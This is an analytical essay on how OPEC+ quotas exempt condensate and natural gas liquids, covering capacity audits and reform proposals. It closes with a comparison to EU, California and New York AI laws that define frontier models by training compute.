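Condensate is the closest substitute for crude. Refiners blend it with heavier crude, and some companies run it through splitters, simple distillation plants that separate it into naphtha, kerosene and diesel. In a research report that The National quoted around 2009, the consultant AJ Troner wrote that condensate had moved from "a specialty niche" into the mainstream of Asian and Gulf trade, where it was affecting gasoline supply as well as petrochemicals. When companies mix condensate into their export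 crude, as some in Nigeria and Russia have done, it replaces crude barrel for barrel because refiners buy it as crude.

A barrel of pure condensate replaces somewhat less crude, since about half or more of it becomes naphtha. In February 2026 naphtha sold for $62.18 a barrel in Rotterdam, according to OPEC's *Monthly Oil Market Report* (2026), while North Sea crude cost $71.09, diesel $94.62 and jet fuel $98.21. Refiners were evidently buying crude for the diesel and jet fuel, and condensate would have given them less of both. Some petrochemical plants use condensate directly, where it competes with naphtha.

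Ethane, propane and butane mostly compete with crude indirectly, although refiners blend some butane into winter gasoline. If a chemical plant switches from naphtha to propane, the price of naphtha falls and refiners earn slightly less from each barrel of crude. Naphtha was already selling for less than crude, so refiners probably process only a little less crude as a result.

A surplus of natural gas liquids (NGLs) need not lower crude prices much, because the two markets can be only loosely linked. The IEA reported that observed world oil stocks rose by 424 million barrels from January through November 2025, with US gas liquids accounting for 63 million of that. The surplus the agency calculated from supply and demand was larger than the one it could observe, and crude prices eased only slightly in November. It attributed much of the mismatch to diverging markets for crude, NGLs and refined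 products.

Competition between natural gas liquids and crude may be growing. The IEA expected petrochemical feedstocks to account for more than 60 percent of growth in world oil demand in 2026, up from 40 percent in 2025. Ethane and propane that meet this demand may reduce sales of naphtha, and therefore of crude.

### How much of a cut they undo

A rough formula combines the growth in exempt liquids with the fraction of it that replaces crude:

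share of the cut undone = growth in exempt liquids × fraction that replaces crude ÷ cut

OPEC's exempt liquids grew by 0.35 million b/d between 2020 and 2024, according to unrevised figures in MEES. That growth can be compared with the 3.6 million b/d that OPEC+ agreed in May 2025 to keep off the market, according to S&P Global's *OPEC+ retains 3.6 mil b/d of group-wide cuts through 2026* (2025).

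| Fraction that replaces crude | Crude replaced (b/d) | Share of the cut undone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70,000 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 175,000 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 280,000 | 8% |
| 1 | 350,000 | 10% |

The example is only illustrative, because it compares growth in OPEC with a cut by the larger OPEC+. Russia and Oman added very roughly 200,000 b/d of condensate over a similar period, which could undo another 5 or 6 percent of the cut. But some of OPEC's growth came before the cuts of 2022 and 2023, and eight members were holding back a further 2.2 million b/d in 2024. OPEC's growth undid only 1 to 6 percent of the combined cut of 5.8 million b/d.

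The fraction depends on the mix of liquids. If 40 percent of the growth was condensate that replaced crude at a rate of 0.9, and the rest was ethane, propane and butane that replaced it at 0.1, the overall fraction would be 0.42 and the growth would have undone about 4 percent of the cut. OPEC reports its exempt liquids as a single total, so the mix is uncertain, but a figure in the middle of the table seems more likely than one at either end.

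The share also rises when OPEC+ relaxes its cuts. By September 2026 the group had reversed 1.65 million b/d of the 3.6 million, leaving about 2 million in force, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady*. The same 350,000 b/d is between 4 and 18 percent of that remaining cut, even though condensate output has not risen. Neither figure has much to do with the price at the moment, because most Gulf members are pumping well below their quotas. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Novak said on 29 November that around 4 million b/d of Gulf oil was not reaching the market, about twice the remaining cut.

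The formula counts all growth in exempt liquids, whatever caused it. But if producers would have extracted the condensate anyway to meet demand for gas, as seems true of most of the big projects, it would have lowered the price with or without a quota. The exemption then harms the group only by letting condensate producers pump the extra crude that a limit on total liquids would have made them hold back.

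### Why the exemption may do little harm

Ministers don't have to set quotas as if exempt liquids didn't exist. OPEC forecasts how much crude the market will need from OPEC+ by taking world demand and subtracting both the output of other countries and the group's own NGLs and non-conventional liquids. With the first two numbers from Argus' *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026), and the third from OPEC, the calculation in millions of b/d is:

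2026: 106.52 − 54.78 − 8.8 = 42.9

2027: 107.86 − 55.39 − 8.9 = 43.6

OPEC published these figures for demand for OPEC+ crude. The IEA similarly groups the alliance's NGLs with outside supply in its forecast revisions, according to the International Energy Forum's *Comparative Analysis of monthly reports on the oil market*. In these forecasts, a barrel of Saudi propane reduces demand for OPEC+ crude as much as a barrel of Brazilian oil does. If ministers expect exempt liquids to grow by 100,000 b/d, they can set crude quotas lower by the same amount, and the price need not fall.

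Cutting crude output to make room for uncounted liquids protects the price better than it protects fairness among members. Suppose a country that produces 5 percent of the group's crude adds 100,000 b/d of condensate, and all members cut crude in proportion to their output to offset it. The country gives up 5,000 b/d of crude and the others give up 95,000 b/d. The price holds, but the country's total liquids output rises by 95,000 b/d at its partners' expense.

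The subtraction also depends on accurate forecasts. OPEC's later revision of its members' exempt liquids for 2024 added 300,000 b/d. Ministers who had relied on the old number would have overestimated the need for their crude by the same amount, unless the demand estimate was also too low. The opposite error is possible if NGLs pile up in storage, as they did in the United States in 2025, because subtracting barrels that aren't meeting demand makes the market look better supplied with crude than it is.

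OPEC members have consumed much of the extra oil themselves. Their NGL output rose by 4.8 million b/d between 1980 and 2016, but their own oil consumption rose by 6.4 million, from 2.6 million to 9.0 million b/d, by Kemp's figures. Production less consumption therefore grew by about 6.3 million b/d, less than the 7.9 million b/d growth in crude output alone. So the rise in NGLs overstates how much more oil reached other countries, especially since the members' new chemical plants probably used some of those liquids.

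The exemption may also keep gas producers in the agreement. Russia accepted a crude cut about 70,000 b/d deeper at the 2019 meeting that exempted its condensate, according to Gulf Times. A country that expects to break its quota every month has little reason to hold back any crude. On this argument, keeping some control over more than 10 million b/d of Russian crude was worth losing some control over the country's condensate, then around 800,000 b/d.

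Other departures make the argument less convincing. Qatar and the UAE both left OPEC, though their condensate and NGLs had been exempt throughout. They might have left sooner under a limit on total liquids, but the exemption was not enough to keep them in.

### Where the exemption does damage

The offset can be far larger for a single country than for the group. In February 2024 Oman pumped 761,900 b/d of crude and 232,500 b/d of condensate, according to S&P Global. That was 121,100 b/d less crude and 119,500 b/d more condensate than in October 2018, the baseline month. If each additional barrel of condensate replaced a full barrel of crude, the increase offset 99 percent of the cut. If each replaced only 0.8 barrels, it offset 79 percent.

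The exemption for condensate favored members with gas fields from early on. Oman's condensate output in the first seven months of 2021 was 28 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Muscat Daily (2021), which works out to about 49,000 b/d more. The growing gas industry would have produced some of that condensate anyway, but a member with the same crude quota and no gas fields could not have made up its losses this way.

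Russia's offset was smaller. In December 2019 the growth in its condensate could have undone at most a quarter of its crude cut.

A uniform cut in crude also reduces total liquids output by different percentages across members. A 10 percent cut lowers total liquids by about 7.7 percent in a country with Oman's February 2024 mix of crude and other liquids, and by about 9 percent in one with Nigeria's October 2026 mix. A country that produces only crude loses the full 10 percent. Members have fought for years over baselines that differ by less. The gap grows with every gas project, which gives members without gas a reason to resent the rule or pump extra crude.

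Oman also shows how little a conformity figure can reveal about supply. The IEA's monthly tables compare each country's crude output with its target. For November 2025 they correctly put Oman 20,000 b/d below its target, but that figure reveals almost nothing about how much oil Oman had taken off the market since 2018. It measures compliance with the agreement, though people often read it as a measure of scarcity.

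### What studies of quota violations measure

Economists have studied cheating on crude quotas far more than the exemption for condensate and natural gas liquids. Their results are still relevant to the exemption, because exempt liquids can weaken a quota only if the quota restrains output.

The political scientist Jeff Colgan doubts that uncounted liquids weaken the quotas. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he found that OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed in 96 percent of months from 1982 to 2009. Nine principal members exceeded theirs by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million b/d. Changes in quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the month-to-month changes in their output. The 70,000 to 350,000 b/d of crude that exempt liquids replaced in the earlier example is small compared with those violations.

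Some of the overproduction Colgan found may be condensate. He took output from the EIA, which has published figures under two definitions of crude. In its world supply table, EIA (2024) counts lease condensate as crude, but a footnote to its OPEC figures puts it among the other liquids. If Colgan used a series that includes condensate, he counted some legal condensate as cheating. The results for individual countries don't settle the question. Algeria, which has a lot of condensate, was over its quota in every month and the UAE in 96 percent of them. But Iran, which has the South Pars gas field, was over in only 72 percent, fewer than any other member. Colgan notes that another economist, Smith, put average overproduction at just 4 percent using ostensibly the same data for a different period.

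Colgan's strongest test compares how quickly 42 countries were using up their oil reserves. OPEC members used theirs up more slowly than other countries, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for reserves per person, investment risk, war and sanctions. The test uses BP production data, which count NGLs together with crude, so a member that cut crude and raised its NGLs by the same amount would show no cut in the data. The exemption could explain part of his finding that membership makes no difference, though probably not most of it, since exempt liquids were a modest share of total production.

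Sayadi and Rajabzadeh (2021) avoid this problem in *A Non-Linear Analysis of the Nature of Quota Violations* by using OPEC's own bulletins, which list NGLs and field condensate separately. They divided crude output by the quota for nine members from 1982 to 2015. They found that members tend to cheat together, and that dependence on oil revenue had about 1.4 times as strong an effect on cheating where oil brought in more than 54 percent of export earnings as where it brought in less. Their model as a whole was only weakly significant. Their data also come from the governments concerned, which have a reason to hide overproduction. Colgan avoided such data for that reason, but the independent data may use the wrong definition of crude.

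The size of the violations varies widely between members. Sayadi and Rajabzadeh cite estimates by Ghoddusi and two co-authors that Saudi Arabia exceeded its quota by about 3.2 percent from 1995 to 2007 and Qatar by 18.5 percent. Qatar was rapidly expanding its condensate output in those years, so its figure would be too high if the data included any condensate. Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad (2017) conclude in *On quota violations of OPEC members* that capacity limits members' output in good times and quotas limit it in bad times. If they are right, the exemption matters most when prices are low, because the quota is then the main restraint on crude while exempt liquids keep flowing. In a boom, every member pumps what it can, so the definition of condensate hardly matters.

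Other work finds that OPEC copes fairly well as a group. *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions* (2018), from the Saudi research center KAPSARC, compares output with targets from 2000 to 2016 and reports that disruptions in single countries usually even out across the organization. Ibrahim and Omoteso found no significant direct effect of members' cheating on oil prices between 2000 and 2012. The extra barrels may have been too few to matter, or other influences on oil prices may have hidden their effect. If open cheating has no detectable effect on prices, a few hundred thousand barrels of condensate and propane are unlikely to have one.

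Griffin and Xiong (1997) stress in *The Incentive to Cheat* that oil is nonrenewable, so a member that overproduces crude today has less to sell later. This discourages cheating, but it probably does less to limit exempt liquids, because the operator of a gas field can't easily save its condensate for a better price if the country needs the gas now.

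## Attempts to close the gap

No reform of the quota system has so far ended the exemption for condensate and NGLs. OPEC agreed on a common definition of condensate, began to judge members by outside estimates instead of their own figures, and in 2025 joined its OPEC+ partners in ordering an audit of how much crude each country can pump. Each change made one kind of evasion harder. Counting the exempt liquids, or counting exports instead of output, would go further, but would reduce oil revenue for members whose consent OPEC+ needs.

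### A shared definition and outside estimates

In June 1988 OPEC's staff experts spent a week trying to agree on a common definition but couldn't, and the ministers dropped the question. The Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Parley Abruptly Breaks Off* quoted the Venezuelan minister, Arturo Hernández Grisanti, as saying, "It is much too complicated." The definition that members accepted by the end of 1989 stopped governments from choosing their own cutoffs, but it didn't settle the status of oil that passes some tests and fails others, such as Nigeria's Agbami.

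A strict 50-degree cutoff would settle such cases, but it would classify Agbami as crude, and probably Akpo too. A large part of Nigeria's exempt output would then count toward its quota, and Nigeria would certainly object. A stepwise test like Alberta's would be fairer, but it needs samples that only the operators have.

Outside estimates stopped governments from judging their own compliance. However, the estimators disagree about Agbami and about how much members pump, and OPEC's 2022 decision to drop the IEA as a source did not resolve the disagreement.

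Governments still report their own figures too, and their incentives can change. In 2025 Iraq reported 236,000 b/d less than the secondary sources estimated. For October 2026, as the capacity audit was ending, it reported 4.888 million b/d, according to UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of production capacity*. That was 397,000 b/d more than the secondary sources' estimate and 457,000 b/d above Iraq's quota. A country that wants a higher capacity figure may gain more from reporting high output than from appearing to comply with its quota. Iraq's output was also recovering quickly from the war, so outsiders may have underestimated it.

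### How the capacity audits work

Members have argued for years over baselines that reflect old output and bargaining more than what each country can pump. In 2024 OPEC+ hired three consultancies, IHS Markit, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, to review members' capacity. The UAE claimed 4.85 million b/d, almost a third more than OPEC's last assessment, and Iraq claimed more than 5.5 million, compared with OPEC's figure of 4.8 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC+ Reopens the Fraught Debate Over Its Members' Oil Production Capacity* (2024). Disagreements over the process delayed the new baselines from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025).

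On 30 November 2025 ministers approved a new mechanism that uses audited capacity as the baseline. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) quotes the definition of maximum sustainable capacity (MSC) as the average amount of crude oil a country can produce within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, including planned maintenance. A field that pumps 100,000 b/d for eleven months and closes for one therefore has a capacity of about 92,000 b/d. The year-long condition excludes short bursts of output, but the auditors also consider planned drilling and new projects, so they must assess a government's plans as well as its existing wells.

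*Nigeria Disadvantaged as OPEC Approves New Oil Production Quota System* (Addeh, 2025) reports that every member's quota would then be the same percentage of its capacity. Members would repeat the capacity assessment every year.

OPEC+ gave most of the work to DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a Dallas consultancy that audited Saudi Aramco's reserves before the company's 2019 share sale. Profit's *OPEC+ members to undergo annual oil capacity audit under new plan* (2025), a Reuters report, says the consultancy was to assess 19 of the 22 countries then in the group. Russia, Iran and Venezuela, which were under US sanctions, objected to an American auditor. OPEC+ planned to have an Indian firm assess Russia and Venezuela. That firm is presumably Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing, which OPEC's secretary-general thanked alongside DeGolyer in November 2026, according to Interfax.

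Iran chose to have its 2027 capacity set at the secondary sources' average for its production in August, September and October 2026. The war began three months after it made that choice, so the figure probably understates what it could pump in peacetime. Iran has no quota at present, so a low figure would hurt it only if it accepted one.

The audits prevent cuts that don't reduce production. PE Media Network gives the example of a country with a baseline of 2 million b/d that can pump only 1.8 million. It could accept a 5 percent cut of 100,000 b/d and still produce at full capacity. With an audited baseline of 1.8 million, the same 5 percent cut would leave a quota of 1.71 million, and the country would have to hold back 90,000 b/d.

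PE Media Network also expects the audits to make cheating much harder, because a country with verified field records will struggle to explain overproduction as a technical error. That seems too optimistic, since an audit establishes a country's production capacity, but OPEC+ still depends on the secondary sources to estimate its actual output.

### Whether the audits rule on condensate

The definition of capacity covers only crude oil, so exempt liquids remain outside both the baseline and the quota. Neither OPEC's statements nor the press accounts of the audits explain how the consultants classify disputed streams, and OPEC+ has not published the results for each country. But the consultants must classify some of these streams. To estimate Nigeria's crude capacity, for example, DeGolyer had to include or exclude Agbami.

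Analysts at Standard Chartered, quoted in Rigzone's *There Have Been 2 Significant OPEC+ Decisions in the Past Week*, thought that setting capacity levels would make it harder for members to hide non-compliance behind "vague (or shifting) definitions". This should be true of the baseline but is less clear for monthly output, because the secondary sources can classify a field differently from the auditors, and the country then gains or loses from the mismatch.

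Suppose quotas are 90 percent of capacity and Agbami can and does produce 80,000 b/d, roughly its 2025 output. The table shows the effect on how much other crude Nigeria may pump, compared with leaving Agbami out of both calculations.

| Agbami in the audit | Agbami in monthly output | Change in room for other crude (b/d) |
|---|---|---|
| condensate | condensate | 0 |
| crude | crude | −8,000 |
| crude | condensate | +72,000 |
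| condensate | crude | −80,000 |

If Agbami has the same label during the capacity audit and for the rest of the year, the choice between crude and condensate is worth only 8,000 b/d to Nigeria. If the labels differ, the gap between the best and worst cases is 152,000 b/d. Nigeria could therefore benefit from calling Agbami crude while auditors measure its capacity and condensate for the rest of the year.

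The audits may also change what members invest in. Under a fixed quota, a new crude field was worth nothing to the invented country while it had other wells idle. If its quota is instead 90 percent of audited capacity, and that capacity is 1,000,000 b/d, a new 100,000 b/d crude field raises the quota from 900,000 to 990,000 b/d, and condensate loses most of its advantage.

However, the extra quota comes mainly from other members. If the group's capacity is 40 million b/d and it wants to keep total quotas at 36 million, the percentage falls slightly and the country gains about 87,500 b/d from its partners. If every member expanded by a tenth, they would all have spent money without raising their quotas. PE Media Network warns of such a capacity race, which could create a surplus if members sold the extra oil.

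Nigerian officials already describe their plans differently. In July 2025 the oil minister, Heineken Lokpobiri, said that growth to 3 million b/d would come from condensate. In November 2026 he said he wanted future capacity reviews to take account of progress toward 3 million b/d of crude, according to Vanguard's *OPEC assesses Nigeria's oil capacity above 1.5m bpd quota* (2026). The newspaper may be using "crude" loosely, but the head of NNPC, Bayo Ojulari, had also given a target of 2.5 million b/d of crude and 500,000 b/d of condensate, according to Addeh's *With Eyes on Higher Output, NNPC Says Nigeria May Request 25% Additional* (2025).

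### The delay to June 2027

The auditors were due to finish in September 2026. The Iran war had delayed projects across the Gulf, and some countries had not sent their data by early October, according to The Straits Times' *OPEC+ delays oil capacity review after Iran war disrupts expansion plans*. OPEC announced on 16 November that the assessment had ended.

Iraq disputed the auditors' estimate of its production capacity, 4.9 million b/d. Its oil minister, Basim Mohammed Khudair, wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. Other reports put Iraq's claim at around 6 million. The IEA's estimate of 4.87 million, cited in Fakti.bg's *Iraq disputes OPEC+ assessment of its oil capacity*, supports the auditors' figure.

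| Estimate of Iraq's capacity | Capacity (million b/d) | Quota at 90 percent (million b/d) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | 4.87 | 4.38 |
| OPEC+ audit | 4.9 | 4.41 |
| Khudair's letter | 5.2 | 4.68 |
| Higher Iraqi claim | about 6 | about 5.4 |

If Iraq's quota were set at 90 percent of its capacity, the audit's capacity figure would leave the quota roughly where it is now, at 4.431 million b/d, and Khudair's would raise it by about 250,000 b/d. Iraq has asked for much more. According to Shafaq News' *Iraq denies OPEC exit plans, dispute with Saudi Arabia*, its deputy prime minister for energy spoke of a quota of 5.9 million b/d, which would imply a capacity of nearly 6.6 million b/d.

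On 29 November 2026 ministers endorsed the assessment "as a reference" for 2027 baselines (quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity*, 2026) but did not set any. Some members will continue talks with the consultants until the end of March 2027, and the ministers postponed the decision on quotas until 6 June, or earlier if the market allows. Business Today reports that Kazakhstan also thought its figure too low, but the country's energy ministry denies this.

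Waiting made sense because nobody knows how quickly Gulf exports will recover. But the delay leaves little time for the new system to operate in 2027. Baselines agreed in June could apply to only about half the year, and the assessment for 2028 is due to begin in March, when members may still be contesting the previous one.

Any increase for Iraq would also come at a bad time for the others. Waters reports in *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* that the consultancy Rystad Energy expects demand for crude from the 17 countries with quotas to average 28.5 million b/d in the first quarter, while their combined quotas are 34.45 million. Matching that demand would require cutting the total by about 17 percent, and a larger quota for Iraq would mean deeper cuts for the other countries.

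### A quota on total liquids

The most direct remedy would be a single limit on crude, condensate and NGLs. A country that added condensate would then have to pump less crude. The non-OPEC members of OPEC+ had a version of this rule, covering crude and condensate, until Russia persuaded the group to abandon it in December 2019.

If ministers added exempt liquids to both baselines and output, no country would lose at first, but those that expect their exempt liquids to grow would lose later. Saudi Arabia is the most important of these because it aims to produce about 630,000 b/d of condensate and NGLs from Jafurah by 2030. Under a limit on total liquids, it might have to shut in an equal amount of crude, or 6 percent of its present quota. Oman would lose the exemption that let it offset nearly all of its crude cuts.

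Nigeria could gain from a total limit. Its condensate output fell from 348,000 b/d in December 2020 to about 177,000 in October 2026, so a limit with a 2020 baseline would have let it produce another 171,000 b/d of crude. Its ministers would probably still oppose the limit if they believe their condensate forecasts.

Besides its political problems, a total limit would count a barrel of propane the same as a barrel of crude, although propane does much less to replace crude in the market and usually sells for less. A country at its limit might then burn off the gas from its oil wells rather than collect the propane. According to Shafaq News' *Baghdad seeks higher OPEC quota, US oil investment*, Iraq is trying to bring in foreign companies to capture such gas, so it would have a fair complaint.

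Counting crude and condensate but leaving out the lighter NGLs would avoid most of that cost. It would also end the argument over Agbami, since the field's output would count whether it was called crude or condensate. Producers could still get condensate classed as NGLs by recovering it at a gas plant instead of at the well, as US companies could under the export ban. The rule would therefore have to define condensate by its composition, regardless of where producers recover it.

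Enforcement would also need figures for each country's exempt liquids, which OPEC doesn't publish and Russia keeps secret.

### A quota on exports

Venezuela proposed a limit on exports in 1996, when it was a major quota violator by outside estimates. Its energy minister, Erwin Arrieta, said it was unfair for the quota to include oil used at home, because this treated countries with large and small domestic markets alike. Venezuela had a quota of 2.359 million b/d and supplied about 378,000 b/d of liquids to its own market, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuela* (1996).

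Arrieta put output at 2.37 million b/d, 11,000 b/d above the quota. If OPEC had applied the same quota to exports alone, Venezuela would have been about 367,000 b/d below its limit without pumping any less. A consistent rule would have subtracted domestic use from the quota too, leaving Venezuela still 11,000 b/d over. The country would then have gained only as its domestic consumption grew. Arrieta said he was "very optimistic" that the ministers would agree. In June they raised the group's ceiling by 513,000 b/d to reflect Iraq's expected return to the market and Gabon's departure, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC oil ministers hike quota; small producer Gabon exits* (1996), but they continued to apply the quotas to output.

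Kemp later made a better case for the idea, arguing that the world market depends on OPEC members' net exports. Their home consumption rose from 18 percent of crude output in 1982 to as much as 28 percent in 2016. Outsiders can also track tankers much more easily than they can measure the output of wells. This advantage is smaller for Iraq, which sends some crude to Syria by truck and to Turkey by pipeline.

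Iraq's minister already talks as if the quota covered exports. On 7 November 2026, Khudair said that Iraq produced more than 5 million b/d while respecting an export limit of 4.33 million, according to Report.az's *Iraq in talks with OPEC to increase oil export quota* (2026). Iraq has no export limit, but if ministers had set one at its production quota of 4.431 million b/d, Iraq could have exported over 800,000 b/d more than the 3.6 million it was shipping that month.

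An export limit would hurt Saudi Arabia differently from a total-liquids limit, because it would stop the kingdom from exporting the 500,000 b/d of crude that its new gas should free from domestic use, which the present rule allows. Kuwait has a small population, so it would have little growth in domestic demand to exempt. Countries with large populations or new refineries, including Iraq and Nigeria, would do better. Ojulari has already cited demand from Nigerian refineries as a reason for a higher production quota.

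An export limit would also have to cover refined products, or members could evade it by exporting diesel instead of crude. OPEC's refining capacity more than doubled between 1980 and 2016, from 5.3 to 11.8 million b/d. Even a limit on all liquid fuels would miss ethane that leaves the country as plastic. An export limit would reward smuggling by leaving the smuggled barrels uncounted. Lokpobiri told S&P Global that Nigeria's former fuel subsidy had in effect subsidized neighboring countries, because smugglers carried the cheap fuel across the border.

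### Fixed labels for each field

OPEC+ could instead keep the exemption and, when it sets a baseline, list each field as producing crude or condensate. The auditors and the secondary sources would both have to use this list. A government could change a field's label only at the next annual assessment, and the change would apply to both capacity and output.

The rule would have denied Nigeria most of what it sought in 2020, when it wanted to remove Agbami from its output but not from its baseline. It would also make classification matter less. If a field has the same label in baseline and output, and quotas are 90 percent of capacity, relabeling it gains a country a tenth of the field's output. Deeper cuts increase the gain, but even at the 22.8 percent cut Nigeria promised in 2020, relabeling an 80,000 b/d field would gain it only about 18,000 b/d.

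Fixed labels would not limit growth in undisputed condensate, so Oman, Russia and Saudi Arabia would have no reason to oppose them on that account. New fields would need a label before their first cargo, preferably based on a reservoir sample that the auditor has tested. Some old fields would need a new label, because an operator may drain the oil from a reservoir and then produce the gas above it, and a permanent crude label would discourage the gas production.

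The main losers would be members with very light oil that want to be able to relabel it. They would have to give the auditors field data, which, according to PE Media Network, many OPEC+ governments treat as a state secret. The private companies that serve as secondary sources would also have to accept OPEC's list over their own judgment. A published list would let anyone check the result, but OPEC+ hasn't published even national capacity totals.

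### Why reform is hard

Members that dislike a reform can leave. Angola did so at the start of 2024 after receiving a lower target than it wanted. The UAE had pushed for a quota that reflected its new capacity, but left in May 2026, before the audits could give it one. It has since raised output to record levels. Iraq's prime minister raised the possibility of leaving at a government meeting last summer, and the oil ministry persuaded him to ask for a higher quota instead, according to two sources in a Reuters report summarized by Shafaq News. Iraq denies that it plans to leave and calls its dispute over the audit "purely technical".

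Reform of the exemption also lacks the powerful sponsors it had in the 1980s. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pushed for a common definition then because other countries were doing the relabeling, and both could threaten to flood the market if they didn't get it. Saudi Arabia now has the most to lose from a limit on total liquids, and Russia, the largest non-OPEC member of OPEC+, asked for its exemption. Members with little gas would benefit most from reform, but none of them could make a threat on that scale except perhaps Iraq, which is using its leverage to get a bigger crude quota.

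## The same problem in limits on AI training compute and frontier models

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also use an easily stated number in place of what legislators care about. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws imposing safety duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. All three identify those models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators then have to decide which operations count as training, much as OPEC had to decide which liquids count as crude.

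These laws make developers test their models and report on them, but they don't cap how capable a model may be. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed limits that would. Its rival Anthropic replied that the proposed measure leaves out a large part of what makes models capable.

### Why the laws use training compute

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers show the model a huge amount of text and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word). A larger model or more text takes more arithmetic and usually gives a more capable result. A common rule of thumb is:

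training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^23.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count training compute because the Commission thought it infeasible to list precisely what a general-purpose model must be able to do. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that the figure is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

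API gravity has the same weakness when used as a test for condensate. But any inspector with a sample can measure gravity, whereas only the developer knows how much compute a training run took.

The choice of cutoff also depends on which examples officials have in mind. The Commission's draft treated models trained with more than 10^22 operations as general-purpose, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The final guidelines use 10^23. The Commission explains in a footnote that the smaller models among its examples came from universities and research non-profits, which it decided were unrepresentative of what the law should cover. The cutoff is only an indicator. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the cutoff can be if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

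### What each law counts

Developers use compute at several stages. After pretraining, the first training run, they usually fine-tune the model on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. They may use an existing model to write training text, called synthetic data. In distillation, they train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. After release, the model uses more compute for every question it answers.

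The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must then evaluate the model, work to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

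The Commission's guidelines have the widest count, including all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. PPC Land lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning updates the parameters too, so it should count. Compute used to answer users' questions doesn't. For a distilled model, developers must also include the compute that went into the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Somebody who modifies another company's model generally takes over the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

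California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or the compute a model uses when it runs.

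SB 53 defines developers separately from models. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that slightly modifies somebody else's frontier model would therefore probably not become a frontier developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

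New York's RAISE Act was originally broader than California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the dollar figure and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley describes the new definition as following California's, so the two states presumably count the same operations.

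| | EU guidelines | California, and New York as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Synthetic data | counts | not mentioned |
| Distillation | original model's compute counts too | not mentioned; New York removed its clause |
| Modified models | modifier usually responsible if it uses over a third of the original compute | developer's own modifications count |
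| Answering users | doesn't count | not mentioned |

The EU and California also differ on models that a company has not released. The AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. California's law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

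### One developer's models under different counts

A hypothetical developer pretrains a large model with 60 × 10^24 operations. It uses another 30 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 15 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data. It then distills a small model from the large one. Training the small model takes 4 × 10^24 operations, fine-tuning it takes 1 × 10^24, and generating the large-model outputs it learns from takes 3 × 10^24.

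The table gives running totals in units of 10^24 operations, so the EU threshold is 10 and the American one is 100.

| What the count includes | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, or the small model's main training run | 60 | 4 |
| plus reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 95 | 5 |
| plus synthetic data | 110 | 8 |
| plus the compute of the original model | 110 | 118 |

The large model exceeds the EU threshold however its compute is counted. In California it reaches 95 on the items that the law lists, just short of the threshold for a frontier model, and 110 if synthetic data counts. The law lists what the total "shall include", so one could argue that other training compute belongs in it too. If that argument succeeds, regulators would still have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate text that the developer threw away.

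The small model exceeds the EU threshold only in the last row. The guidelines use one notion of training compute throughout, so the original model's 110 should put the small model well above 10. Under California's law and New York's amended law, the small model's total is at most 8, so it is far from being a frontier model.

New York's original law would have covered the small model only if the large one qualified. If the 15 × 10^24 operations used for synthetic data were left out, the large model's total would have been 95 × 10^24 and neither model would have been a frontier model. If they were counted, the total would have been 110 × 10^24 and both would have been frontier models, assuming the large model cost enough.

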